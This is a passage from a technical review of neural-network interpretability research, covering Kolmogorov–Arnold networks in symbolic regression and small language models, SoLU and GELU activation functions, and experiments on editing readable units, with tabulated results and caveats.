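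Bagrow and Bongard measure the problem using *symbolic fidelity*, the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of named functions can match within a set tolerance. They warn that even a network with a perfect score can produce a cumbersome formula.

### Choosing functions during training

Their remedy is to let the network choose among named functions while it trains. In their *softly symbolified* KAN (S2KAN), each curve is a sum of candidate terms, such as x, sin(x), 1/x and a full spline. Each term has a gate, and training gradually pushes the gates towards open or closed. The quantity that training minimises is essentially

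½ log(mean squared error) + β k log(n)/(2n)

where k is the expected number of parameters in use, n is the number of training examples and β sets the price of complexity. As in the formula from Gauderis and colleagues, a shorter description is better. With 800 examples and β = 1, one more parameter has to reduce the squared error by about 0.8 percent to be worth including. A spline counts as 15 parameters and has to reduce it by about 12 percent.

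Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with the standard KAN on four real datasets. The last column uses a strict tolerance (R² of at least 0.9999) and at most two terms per curve. All figures are medians over 30 training runs.

| Dataset | R², KAN / S2KAN | Curves, KAN / S2KAN | Symbolic fidelity, KAN / S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | 0.911 / 0.912 | 30 / 26 | 27% / 50% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 / 0.894 | 448 / 61 | 3% / 85% |
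| Power plant output | 0.932 / 0.937 | 25 / 16 | 0% / 64% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 / 0.682 | 30 / 16 | 0% / 39% |

S2KAN was slightly more accurate on two datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two. The strict tolerance does not fully explain the standard KAN's low scores. With one named function per curve and an R² threshold of 0.99, as Alves and Vicente used, 3 to 26 percent of the standard KAN's curves pass, compared with 25 to 82 percent for S2KAN. The measure somewhat favours S2KAN because its training can use many of the functions used in the test.

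The simpler networks also made fewer physically implausible predictions. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the standard KAN predicted a noticeable loss of strength at some age for 63.5 percent of the recipes tested. S2KAN did so for 8.8 percent, although its average error was higher. The two methods also used different loss functions, so Bagrow and Bongard do not attribute the improvement to the gates alone.

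Named functions still need careful interpretation, because they can fit the data without reflecting the underlying process. In one S2KAN, the largest contribution to the effect of age on concrete passes through sine and cosine terms, although concrete does not age periodically. Over the range in the data, these terms combine into a rise that gradually slows, but they could behave quite differently beyond that range.

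Penalizing complexity too heavily can remove something essential from a model. Bagrow and Bongard also modelled two chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow over time. On the Ikeda map, a model from optics, S2KAN used 60 percent fewer parameters and cut the typical prediction error from 0.014 to 0.003. On a model of three interacting species, the same setting made the one-step error about five times larger. The error was still tiny, but the typical network no longer behaved chaotically over long periods, so its formula would have misled an ecologist about the system's main feature.

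Other groups are working on the same weakness. *Symbolic-KAN* (2026) builds a discrete symbolic structure into the network, and *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) aims to make the conversion to formulas more robust.

### Which targets suit a KAN

A KAN can gain accuracy and readability together when a few smooth curves and additions are enough to build the target. Having few inputs helps, but the structure matters more. One of Liu and colleagues' test functions has 100 inputs and the form

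exp(average of sin²(πxᵢ/2))

A [100, 1, 1] KAN represents this function with 101 curves, of which 100 have the same shape, so one sentence can describe them all. KANs had a particularly large advantage over ordinary networks on it.

A network with few inputs can still be unreadable. The conference version includes an experiment in which networks learned an image as a function of two coordinates. On an image of turbulent flow, a KAN scored 62 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, where higher is better. An ordinary network with about the same number of parameters scored 33, and one with sine activation functions scored 52. The KAN took about 29 minutes to train, compared with 2 for the ordinary network and 7 for the sine network. Its flexible curves made it more accurate, but with a shape of [2, 128, 128, 128, 128, 1] it had 49,536 of them, too many for anyone to read.

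With many inputs that interact in complicated ways, the choice is closer to the one that additive models offer. Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2025), in *KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks?*, trained KANs to distinguish two kinds of simulated particle collision by 22 measurements. Both produce a Higgs boson, one with a single top quark and the other with a pair. A network that keeps 70 percent of the single-quark events should let through as few of the others as possible:

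| Network | Curves | Unwanted events let through |
|---|---|---|
| KAN, 22–1 | 22 | 8.8% |
| KAN, 22–45–1 | 1,035 | 6.6% |
| Best ordinary network | none | 6.7% |

The 22–1 network is an additive model followed by a fixed sigmoid. Its curves resemble a quantity physicists already use, the logarithm of how much more likely a measurement is in one kind of event than in the other. Ranking the inputs by the size of their curves also gave similar results to ranking them by two standard measures of importance. Erdmann and colleagues consider such small KANs promising when a moderate loss of accuracy is acceptable.

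The 22–45–1 network, which has the shape used in Kolmogorov's theorem, proved too complex to interpret. Any gain in accuracy over an ordinary network was too small to matter in practice, and KANs did not need fewer parameters on this task. Even a 22–3–1 network, with 69 curves, was harder to read than the additive one. Each measurement passes through three different curves, none of which looks like the familiar likelihood curve, and a curve's size no longer shows how important its input is.

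## A Kolmogorov–Arnold network inside a small language model

A feed-forward layer in a language model receives hundreds of numbers for each token, and none is a named measurement like a speed or a price. Alves and Vicente used KANs as the feed-forward layers of a transformer small enough for them to examine every curve. They varied how complicated the curves could be and measured how readable the curves remained.

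### A curve for every pair of numbers

The transformer has six blocks and represents each token by 384 numbers. An ordinary feed-forward layer would have 1,536 units between its 384 inputs and 384 outputs. The KAN version connects inputs to outputs directly, with a spline curve on each of the 384 × 384 = 147,456 connections. Six such layers have 884,736 curves. At the coarsest setting, a grid size of 2, each curve has six trainable numbers. The whole model then has 9.83 million parameters, compared with 11.62 million for the same model with ordinary feed-forward layers.

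Each output of a KAN layer is a sum of curves, one for each of the layer's 384 inputs, so a single layer can't compute the XOR of two inputs, however flexible the curves are. The model as a whole can still represent such interactions between inputs, because later layers apply curves to the sums from earlier ones.

Alves and Vicente first trained the model on GuppyLM, a set of 57,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that has the personality of a fish. They measured three properties of the curves:

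- A *nonlinearity score* measures how far a curve departs from a straight line. At grid size 2, 87.8 percent of the curves score above 0.1. The cut-off matters, since about 97 percent score above 0.05 and 67 percent above 0.2.
- The *four-shape share* comes from a statistical method that looks for a few basic shapes and rebuilds every curve in a layer by adding them in different proportions. Four shapes per layer account for 99.9 percent of the variation among the curves.
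- The *formula-fit share* is the share of the most active curves that closely match one of the paper's six simple functions. It is 97 percent.

The results barely changed between training runs. They were also similar on BabyLM, a corpus of about 10 million words with a much larger vocabulary.

### What untrained curves score

These figures seem to describe a network that has learned something simple. To check, Alves and Vicente took the same measurements on networks with random, untrained curves. These are the results for the BabyLM model at grid size 2:

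| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity score above 0.1 | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive curves | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Four-shape share | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Formula-fit share | 92.8% | 64.3% |

Only the formula-fit share changes much with training. The four-shape share is high because every curve at this grid size is a weighted sum of the same six functions, so six shapes would always account for everything and four leave out very little. An earlier draft of the paper gave 82.3 percent for untrained curves, which would have suggested that training made the curves simple. Alves and Vicente withdrew that figure because they couldn't reproduce it at this grid size.

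The nonlinearity score doesn't distinguish KANs from ordinary networks. Its median is 0.28 to 0.29 for the trained KANs, 0.27 for the untrained one, and 0.28 for an ordinary feed-forward layer, where Alves and Vicente traced how values respond to single inputs.

Training seems to make the most active curves smoother, since the share that passes the formula-fit test rises by almost 30 percentage points. But nearly two thirds of the untrained curves also pass. A spline with a grid size of 2 is only two cubic pieces joined smoothly in the middle, so a single cubic often comes close.

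### Finer grids

Alves and Vicente then trained the GuppyLM model with finer grids, continuing for longer where the validation loss was slow to settle.

| Grid size | Validation loss | Four-shape share | Four-shape share, untrained | Formula-fit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 65% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | not given | 1% |

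The network with a grid size of 20 had not reached a comparable loss after 16,000 steps, twice the usual number, so the last row is weak evidence of how readable a working model would be. The other rows do show that the formula fits depended on the coarse grid. Bagrow and Bongard argue that the standard KAN's reliance on flexible curves makes it less interpretable, and this dependence is the clearest evidence for their claim in a language model.

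The first three losses get worse with each finer grid, so the finer grids made the curves harder to describe without improving accuracy. The difference between grid sizes 2 and 5 is 0.024, twice the gap between the best and worst of the nine kinds of network that Alves and Vicente compare on the same data. They describe the three losses as comparable and attribute the fall in readability to the capacity of the curves. The losses are close relative to 3.55, the loss from predicting each token from the previous one alone.

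A shortage of parameters doesn't explain the KAN's result. With a grid size of 5, the KAN has about 12.5 million parameters, more than the model with ordinary layers, which reached a loss of 0.277.

A finer grid can still make a network more expressive. An evenly spaced grid of size 2 has one interior breakpoint, the midpoint, which is also a breakpoint at size 10. Within the grid's range, curves at size 10 can therefore reproduce any curve at size 2 exactly. Curves at size 5 can only come close, because that grid has no breakpoint at the midpoint. The network with a grid size of 10 could have represented essentially the same solution as the one with a grid size of 2, but training arrived at a worse one.

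Validation loss alone does not show whether the finer network overfitted or was hard to train. Liu and colleagues' method of training on a coarse grid and then refining it would help tell these apart. A network refined from grid size 2 to grid size 10 would start with simple curves and a loss of about 0.288, and researchers could track how both changed with further training.

In theory, the extra expressive power is considerable. Noorizadegan and colleagues give a theorem on converting a KAN into an ordinary network whose activation function is max(0, x)ᵏ, where k is the degree of the spline pieces. For a KAN of width W and grid size G, an ordinary network of width

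(G + 2k + 1) × W²

is enough. For cubic splines and a width of 384, that is about 1.3 million units at grid size 2 and 2.5 million at grid size 10. A smaller network might also do.

However, all of this extra flexibility is in functions of a single input. If the model needs to combine inputs more than it needs intricate curves, a finer grid adds the wrong kind of flexibility. This would fit the results, although the experiments don't test it directly.

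### Removing the least active curves

Since few curves are completely inactive, a shorter explanation would have to leave out some that do a little. Alves and Vicente ranked the curves by activity, which they can calculate from the curves without running any text through the model, and set the least active to zero. For comparison, they removed units from the ordinary layers, starting with those that activated least on real text. The table gives the validation loss after each removal:

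| Share removed | KAN, least active | KAN, random | Ordinary, least active | Ordinary, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.290 | 0.480 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

The activity ranking identifies curves that the model can do without. Removing the least active 40 percent raises the loss by 0.020, compared with 0.029 when the same share of ordinary units is removed. Alves and Vicente conclude that their ranking works at least as well as one based on data. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because at 20 and 30 percent, removing ordinary units at random does slightly less harm than removing the least active ones. The ordinary network also has the lower loss until half of each network has been removed.

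Pruning a quarter of the curves leaves about 660,000. In Liu and colleagues' example with two inputs, pruning reduced 15 curves to three, and a person could then name each one.

### Comparisons with ordinary layers

On GuppyLM, the KAN with a grid size of 2 had a higher loss than the ordinary network (0.288 against 0.277) and took twice as long to generate text. The KAN had fewer parameters, which may explain some of the difference in loss.

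Two other designs from the KAN family did better. One builds its curves from Chebyshev polynomials and the other from rational functions. The Chebyshev version matched the ordinary network's loss, though SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current language models, did slightly better than either of them. These two KAN designs keep both weight tables of an ordinary layer and add learned curves that whole groups of values share, so they are closer to networks with rational activation functions than to a KAN with a curve on every connection. A single curve in them doesn't show how one input affects one output, so their results don't establish that the more readable design is competitive.

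The most thorough comparison used BabyLM, with ten training runs for each of four designs of about 13.8 million parameters:

| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Rational | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary (GELU) | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

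BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and the score is how often the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. EWoK tests world knowledge in a similar way. Random guessing gives 50 percent on all three tests.

The differences in validation loss are small but highly reliable. They don't carry over to the tests, where grammar scores are within a percentage point of each other and world-knowledge scores are no better than guessing. The rational network's 0.7-point lead over the ordinary one on BLiMP is statistically reliable, but the ordinary network scores highest on the supplement.

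The B-spline KAN, the design with readable curves, did worse than these four designs. In a comparison with fewer runs, it scored about 59 percent on BLiMP, roughly four points lower, and its validation loss was about 0.25 higher.

Chebyshev layers are also slower than ordinary ones. On an Apple M4 Pro chip, a Chebyshev layer took 20 milliseconds and an ordinary one about 2, although the two need almost the same amount of arithmetic. Around 90 percent of the time went on evaluating the curves, for which the software had no optimised routine. Compiling the layer halved the time. On an Nvidia graphics card, the layer was 5.5 times slower than an ordinary one. Better software would probably narrow this gap.

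### Larger models

Alves and Vicente also tried two larger models, with one run of each configuration. The first, with 125 million parameters, had a curve on every connection but built the curves without splines. Its *perplexity* was 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary network of the same size. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.)

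The second used rational functions and had about 286 million parameters. Its loss, in bits per byte of text, was 0.890 when the values were divided into four groups with a curve each, and 0.903 with eight groups. Here, too, the more flexible version did worse, whereas Yin and colleagues found that more groups improved an image model. SwiGLU had a lower loss than either version, at 0.846. Training the four-group version for longer with gentler settings reduced its loss to 0.862, but Alves and Vicente did not extend the SwiGLU run to match.

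Spline KANs can do little better than uniform guessing at this scale. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Fourier Networks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 small with KAN feed-forward layers that had 478 million parameters instead of 117 million. After 304 hours of training on WikiText, its perplexity was 39,782. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257. A version with curves built from sine and cosine waves reached 180.9, slightly better than the ordinary model's 184.5, but it had 11 million more parameters than the ordinary model. Both figures are high for a trained language model, so the small difference is weak evidence that the sine and cosine version is better.

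*Quantum Variational Activation Functions Empower Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Its curves are the outputs of simulated one-qubit quantum circuits, which behave like sums of waves. The researchers replaced the linear layers in GPT-2's transformer blocks with modules that compress the representation, pass it through a small KAN and expand it again. The new model had 41 million parameters instead of 124 million and reached a lower perplexity in training. But they compared it only with a full-size ordinary model, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the curves from that of the compression. Both models also processed only one text at a time, which makes training noisy. The compression also makes the curves harder to interpret, because each one receives a mixture of many numbers from the original representation.

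Replacing only some of the layers seems safer. UCSC OSPO's *Wrapping Up KALLM* (2025), a project report, describes putting polynomial KANs in the last feed-forward blocks of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Performance stayed within the original model's range.

KAN curves can also play a much smaller role, helping to compress a model's table of word vectors. In *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression*, Giudice and Russo Russo (2026) reduced the vectors from 50 numbers per word to 25 and used 1,250 learned curves to recover the originals. This took 1.2 percent more parameters than the usual linear method. Performance on word-similarity and analogy tests fell by an average of 16.4 percent, against 28.8 percent for the linear method. After further training, the smallest losses were 11.7 percent with the curves and 17.1 percent with the linear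 method. They suggest that KANs remain rare in language processing because they are unstable to train and language data lacks the smoothness that suits them.

Barez and colleagues likewise consider KANs unproven at the scale of large language models.

### Whether the curves explain the model

Looking at each of the 884,736 curves for one second would take more than ten days without a break. With the four shared shapes in each layer, a reader would have only 24 shapes to look at, but would also need about 3.5 million numbers to know how much of each shape every curve contains. That is about half the 7.1 million weights in the ordinary feed-forward layers, but the description is still almost entirely an unreadable table of numbers.

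The shared shapes also make the KAN more like an ordinary network than it seems. If every curve in a layer is a mixture of four shapes, the layer can apply each shape to each of its 384 inputs and then take weighted sums of the results. This is a layer of 1,536 units with fixed activation functions, the same number as in the ordinary version. It is simpler because each unit receives only one input, and the output weights distinguish one curve from another.

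A larger obstacle is that the curves connect quantities without known meanings. Suppose one curve shows that the 17th number in a token's representation raises the 203rd when positive and lowers it when negative. The plot is exact, but someone who doesn't know what the two numbers represent learns nothing about language from it. Either number may also be polysemantic. In Gauderis and colleagues' formula, readable curves shorten the description of the components but don't provide the translation into terms a person understands.

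*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Adler, Loevenich and colleagues) addresses this by combining KAN feed-forward layers with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. If people can name those features, the curves describe relationships between named features. Forecasting avoids part of the difficulty because the inputs are past measurements. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a way to turn a KAN's curves into explanations of such forecasts.

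Barez and colleagues list five checks for an explanation of a network: whether it credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it is stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. The curves do well on the first check in a narrow sense, because each one is exactly what its connection computes. They cover every feed-forward layer but not attention or the rest of the model, which together hold nearly half of the parameters.

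The evidence for stability is that overall percentages hardly vary between runs, but two networks can have similar percentages and entirely different curves on corresponding connections. The trained models are available from ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026), so other researchers could compare them curve by curve. The pruning experiment shows that the active curves matter to the loss as a whole, but Alves and Vicente note that claims about circuits would need separate interventions. For example, researchers could find the curves that make a verb agree with its subject, remove them and check that other abilities survive. Alves and Vicente recommend KANs as a tool for studying what small models learn, but their paper includes no test of whether people who see the curves can predict what the model will write.

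## Language models trained with different activation functions

Researchers can choose a fixed activation function to make a network more readable. Unlike a function with a learned shape, it adds no curves to the explanation. They have tried this in language models in two ways. One makes units compete, so that each is more likely to respond to a single thing. The other makes a unit's input weights a better guide to what activates it.

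### SoLU and its hidden features

With the usual activation functions, a unit's output depends only on its own pre-activation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced SoLU, which makes it depend on the rest of the layer too:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The layer's units divide a total share of 1 among themselves, and the exponentials give nearly all of it to the largest pre-activations. In a layer of four units:

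| Pre-activations | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature represented by a single unit passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four units shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favor representing features with their own units.

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, since a network that can't overlap its features can store fewer of them. With layer normalisation added after SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

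Three of the researchers judged whether each unit was readable by looking at text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each unit and called the unit readable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the readable share from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without, a difference of only five units, since they tested 60 from each model. In a 16-layer model, layer normalisation without SoLU produced about half of the improvement.

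Layer normalisation also restored hidden features. It subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which undoes any uniform shrinking. For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). After normalisation, both are (1, 1, −1, −1). A weak pattern that SoLU has almost erased can therefore affect the next layer as much as a strong one.

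The denominator of SoLU cancels out completely:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

where LN is layer normalisation. A model trained with x × exp(x) instead would behave identically. The exponential still favours large pre-activations, but dividing by the total only changes how the activations look before normalisation, which is where the researchers examined them.

One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but it is consistent with other features being hidden in small activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their readability test. The strongest examples show what a unit does when it is very active, which becomes a poor guide to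 the rest of its behaviour when a design favours clean strong activations.

SoLU seems to change what a model represents internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes joining the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trained connection. Joining a SoLU model to a GELU model, in either order, raised the loss more than joining a GELU model to itself. SoLU also helped Elhage and colleagues find units they had missed before. In early layers, where they had made almost no progress, they found separate units for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

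*Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to test a method for describing units automatically. But SoLU models remain uncommon, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a limitation of methods that depend on them.

### How GELU reorders a unit's inputs

Oskin's experiments test how well a unit's input weights agree with the tokens that activate it most. The weights predict the order of pre-activations, but the test compares that prediction with the order of activations, which can differ because of the activation function.

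Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define GELU as x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. Sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, is log(1 + exp(x)). Here are their values at four points:

| Pre-activation | GELU | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
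| −1 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 |

GELU decreases until the pre-activation reaches about −0.75, so below that point a token with a higher pre-activation produces a lower activation. Sigmoid and softplus always increase, so they preserve the order of the pre-activations on any one text, although averaging over many texts can still change the order slightly. ReLU never reverses the order of two tokens, but it gives all tokens with negative pre-activations the same activation, zero.

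In Oskin's GELU model, about 60 percent of pre-activations are below the turning point. To test whether this explains the poor agreement on long lists, Oskin kept the trained model and its pre-activations, changed only the function applied to them before averaging, and used the average pre-activations as the prediction. With GELU, agreement was 67 percent for the top 8 tokens and 55 percent for the top 32. With sigmoid or softplus, it was 96 to 99 percent at every list length tested. GELU must therefore be responsible for the difference.

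It is less clear how much this matters for understanding the unit. GELU's negative outputs all lie between −0.17 and 0, and a list of 256 tokens out of 512 candidates probably includes many that hardly activate the unit. The poor agreement on that list may therefore largely reflect the order of very small outputs. Someone reading the weights could also account for the reversal by applying GELU to each predicted pre-activation, without retraining the model.

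The dip in GELU's curve may also make individual units easier to interpret. In the small artificial networks studied in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), GELU units were most likely to represent a single feature when their biases started near −1, close to the lowest point of the curve.

SoLU fails Oskin's criterion too, because x × exp(x) decreases until x reaches −1. Its designers wanted the inputs that activate a unit to have something in common, which is a different goal from making those inputs predictable from the weights.

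### Training with order-preserving functions

Oskin trained models with the same shape as GPT-2 small using sigmoid, softplus and ReLU activations, with the same data and schedule as the GELU model. In another model, each unit computes two sigmoids, A and B, and outputs A × B and A × (1 − B), which act roughly like "A and B" and "A and not B". This makes the unit a kind of gated unit.

| Activation function | Perplexity | LAMBADA | Agreement, top 8 | Agreement, top 256 |
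|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 19.00–19.65 | 24.8–27.4% | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid | 19.30–19.40 | 24.3–27.4% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus | 19.28–19.78 | 22.4–26.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Two sigmoids | 19.23–19.43 | 23.4–27.4% | 78.8% | 82.8% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. A negative agreement means the weights did worse than a random list.

The order-preserving functions fixed the problem with long lists. Agreement of 82.4 percent is about as high as the test allows, because two lists of the sigmoid model's top 256 tokens, measured on separate sets of texts, agree at only 81.6 percent. Sigmoid, which has an upper limit, scores almost the same as softplus, which has none, so the limit doesn't seem to matter.

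The gain came with little loss in quality. The ranges overlap, although the typical GELU run scored about one percentage point higher on LAMBADA than the typical sigmoid or softplus run. With five to eight good runs of each, Oskin can't rule out a real loss of that size.

The ReLU models did clearly worse than the others. Their perplexity was about 10 percent higher, and their LAMBADA scores, 20.8 to 21.9 percent, were below those of every good run with another function. Hendrycks and Gimpel had likewise found GELU better than ReLU on tasks in vision, language and speech.

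Whether ReLU units are especially readable depends on the scoring method. One method, which ranks the tokens within each text and then averages the ranks, gives ReLU the highest agreement for the top 8 tokens, at 75.6 to 79.5 percent. The method used in the table averages the activations first. With 256 candidate tokens, it gives ReLU 51.3 percent, GELU 59.8 percent and sigmoid 74.3 percent. ReLU units also respond to fewer tokens than sigmoid units, so there is less to read in each one.

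Badly trained runs again looked more readable than good ones. Three of the eight sigmoid runs failed Oskin's quality check, and those three scored between 73.4 and 79.3 percent on the rank-based method, compared with 66.6 to 71.1 percent for the good runs. Two of the three had lost much of the variety in their internal representations, which probably explains their scores. The third had not, and Oskin has no explanation for its score. The good sigmoid runs had slightly more variety than the good GELU runs, so reduced variety does not explain their higher agreement.

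High agreement also doesn't mean that a unit's tokens share a meaning. Oskin found some sigmoid units whose token lists can be described, such as a list of places, but most of what activates a unit still doesn't form a group of similar words. The test covers only the 512 most frequent tokens, and nobody has tested whether people understand these units better.

### Smaller circuits by some counts

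Oskin also counted the components behind each prediction in several ways:

| Activation function | Carry 90% of the prediction | Traced graph | Removal changes the prediction | Enough on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 736 | 13 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | 34 | 99 | 4 | 12 |
| Sigmoid, no penalty | 26 | 122 | 3 | 15 |
| Softplus | 36 | 123 | 5 | 10 |
| ReLU | 32 | 182 | 5 | 13 |
| Two sigmoids | 36 | 120 | 5 | 21 |

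Tracing the graph starts with the components that push directly towards the predicted token, then repeatedly adds the components that supply most of their input until there are no new ones to add. Removing the whole graph changed at least 93 percent of predictions in every model, whereas removing the same number of random components changed at most 9 percent.

GELU has the largest circuits by the first three counts but the smallest by the last. The last count comes from a test that sets every other component at the current position to zero, which may disturb a sigmoid model more because its units are never at zero in normal use. When Oskin instead replaced the other components with a linear estimate of what they normally add, the GELU model needed 18 components and the sigmoid model 4. Whether order-preserving functions shorten the explanation of a prediction therefore depends on what the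 explanation has to do.

It is also uncertain how much of the difference comes from the activation function. All the altered models apply a sigmoid to the values that attention heads collect, squashing them between 0 and 1, but the GELU model does not. The main sigmoid model was also trained with a small penalty for activations near the middle of their range. A version without the penalty gives similar results, so the penalty is probably not important. But Oskin did not train a GELU model with squashed attention values, so the results don't separate the effect of the squashing from that of the activation function.

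Oskin's measurements of public models suggest that squashing attention values may matter. OPT-125M uses ReLU, has ordinary attention values and has as many components as Oskin's models. About 31 of its components account for 90 percent of a prediction, close to the 32 in Oskin's ReLU model. But its traced graph has 700 components, closer to the GELU model's 736 than to the ReLU model's 182. Only 11 percent of its units respond to tokens more selectively than nearly all random directions, compared with 64 percent in Oskin's ReLU model and 38 percent in the GELU model. OPT's training differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Across twelve public models, the number of sources that feed each component did not vary consistently with activation function.

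The tracing method may also favour the sigmoid model. It can't rank a component's sources if their contributions add up to zero or less. This happens for a third of the components in the GELU model's graphs and more than half of those in the sigmoid model's. If the trace stops at those components, the sigmoid graphs will look smaller than they are.

These doubts apply less to the agreement scores, because the experiment that changed only the function applied to the GELU model's pre-activations did not involve attention. However, all the altered models are small, with about 124 million parameters, and were trained for only one pass through a single dataset. SoLU's benefit was much weaker in the largest SoLU model, so results at this scale may not carry over to larger models.

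### Editing a readable unit

If researchers know what activates a unit and what it adds to the output, they should be able to change the model's behaviour by editing that unit. Oskin tested this by adjusting output weights so that a unit would promote a chosen token. In the GELU models, larger adjustments raised the token's score, which the model converts into a probability, by at most 3.3 to 3.9 before they mainly caused damage. The largest increases were 6.3 to 8.4 with sigmoid units and 8.7 to 9.3 with softplus units.

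Edits to the order-preserving models usually disturbed other predictions less for the same effect on the chosen token, though one sigmoid run did worse than one GELU run. There were only two or three runs of each. Oskin's explanation is that an edit acts wherever the unit is active, so editing a unit with several unrelated functions disturbs other predictions more. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out other effects of the squashed attention values or the activation function.

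Adding a new association gave the opposite result. Oskin took a nearly unused unit, set its input weights to detect token A, and set its output weights to promote token B. In the GELU model, this typically moved B from 578th to first place among the model's predictions after A, but left it near 780th place elsewhere. The loss on new text rose only from 3.173 to 3.181.

The same edit fails in a sigmoid model because a sigmoid unit's output is never zero. Suppose A gives the unit a pre-activation of 5 and other tokens give it 0. A GELU unit then outputs about 5 for A and 0 for the others, but a sigmoid unit outputs 0.99 and 0.5. So the sigmoid unit promotes B half as strongly after every other token as after A. In Oskin's measurements, the contrast between A and other tokens was about sixty to one for GELU and two to one for sigmoid.

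A bias would help, because doubling the input weights and subtracting 5 would change the sigmoid outputs to 0.99 and 0.007. Oskin's models have no biases, but part of each layer's input is almost constant, and the edit can use that part to subtract a threshold. The remaining output is small but positive, so B still rises slightly everywhere. A second correction removes this rise by adjusting the output weights of other units in the layer that have nearly constant activations.

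An edit passed if it brought B into the top ten after A, did not promote B elsewhere and raised the loss by less than 10 percent. These are the shares that passed:

| Activation function | Plain edit | With threshold | With correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 25% | 75% | 32% | 67% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| Softplus | 0% | 1% | 9% | 27% |
| ReLU | 1% | 8% | 16% | 36% |
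| Two sigmoids | 0% | 6% | 5% | 33% |

The order-preserving models therefore need a two-part edit, which still works only about half as often as the best GELU edit. The pass rule somewhat favours GELU because it allows an edit to push B down elsewhere, as GELU's slightly negative leftover output does. The other functions can't go below zero, so any leftover output promotes B.

A ReLU unit can output exactly zero, but that isn't enough to prevent an edit from doing damage. Although the unit's contrast between A and other tokens was forty to one, its output for A was only about a ninth of the GELU unit's, so the edit needed much larger weights and did more damage.

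The squashed attention values cause a similar problem. When Oskin tried to install an association in an attention head, the value the head collected differed between inputs with and without A by 0.44 in the GELU model, but by only 0.04 in the sigmoid model. None of these attention edits passed in the sigmoid, softplus or ReLU models, even after a correction.

Oskin had made a stronger case for the link between readability and editing two months earlier. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, used two-sigmoid units and trained them to be decisive, with outputs v close to 0 or 1. A penalty of v(1 − v) encourages this, but its average equals

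μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the unit's average output. A unit that outputs 1 for a tenth of tokens and 0 for the rest has a penalty of 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A unit that always outputs 0 has the same penalty and carries no information. Under strong pressure, training produced many such dead units, which are perfectly simple to describe and useless. Requiring each unit's output to keep a minimum variance fixed this. After that change, Oskin found edits in deep layers 50 to 184 times more local than edits to conventional units.

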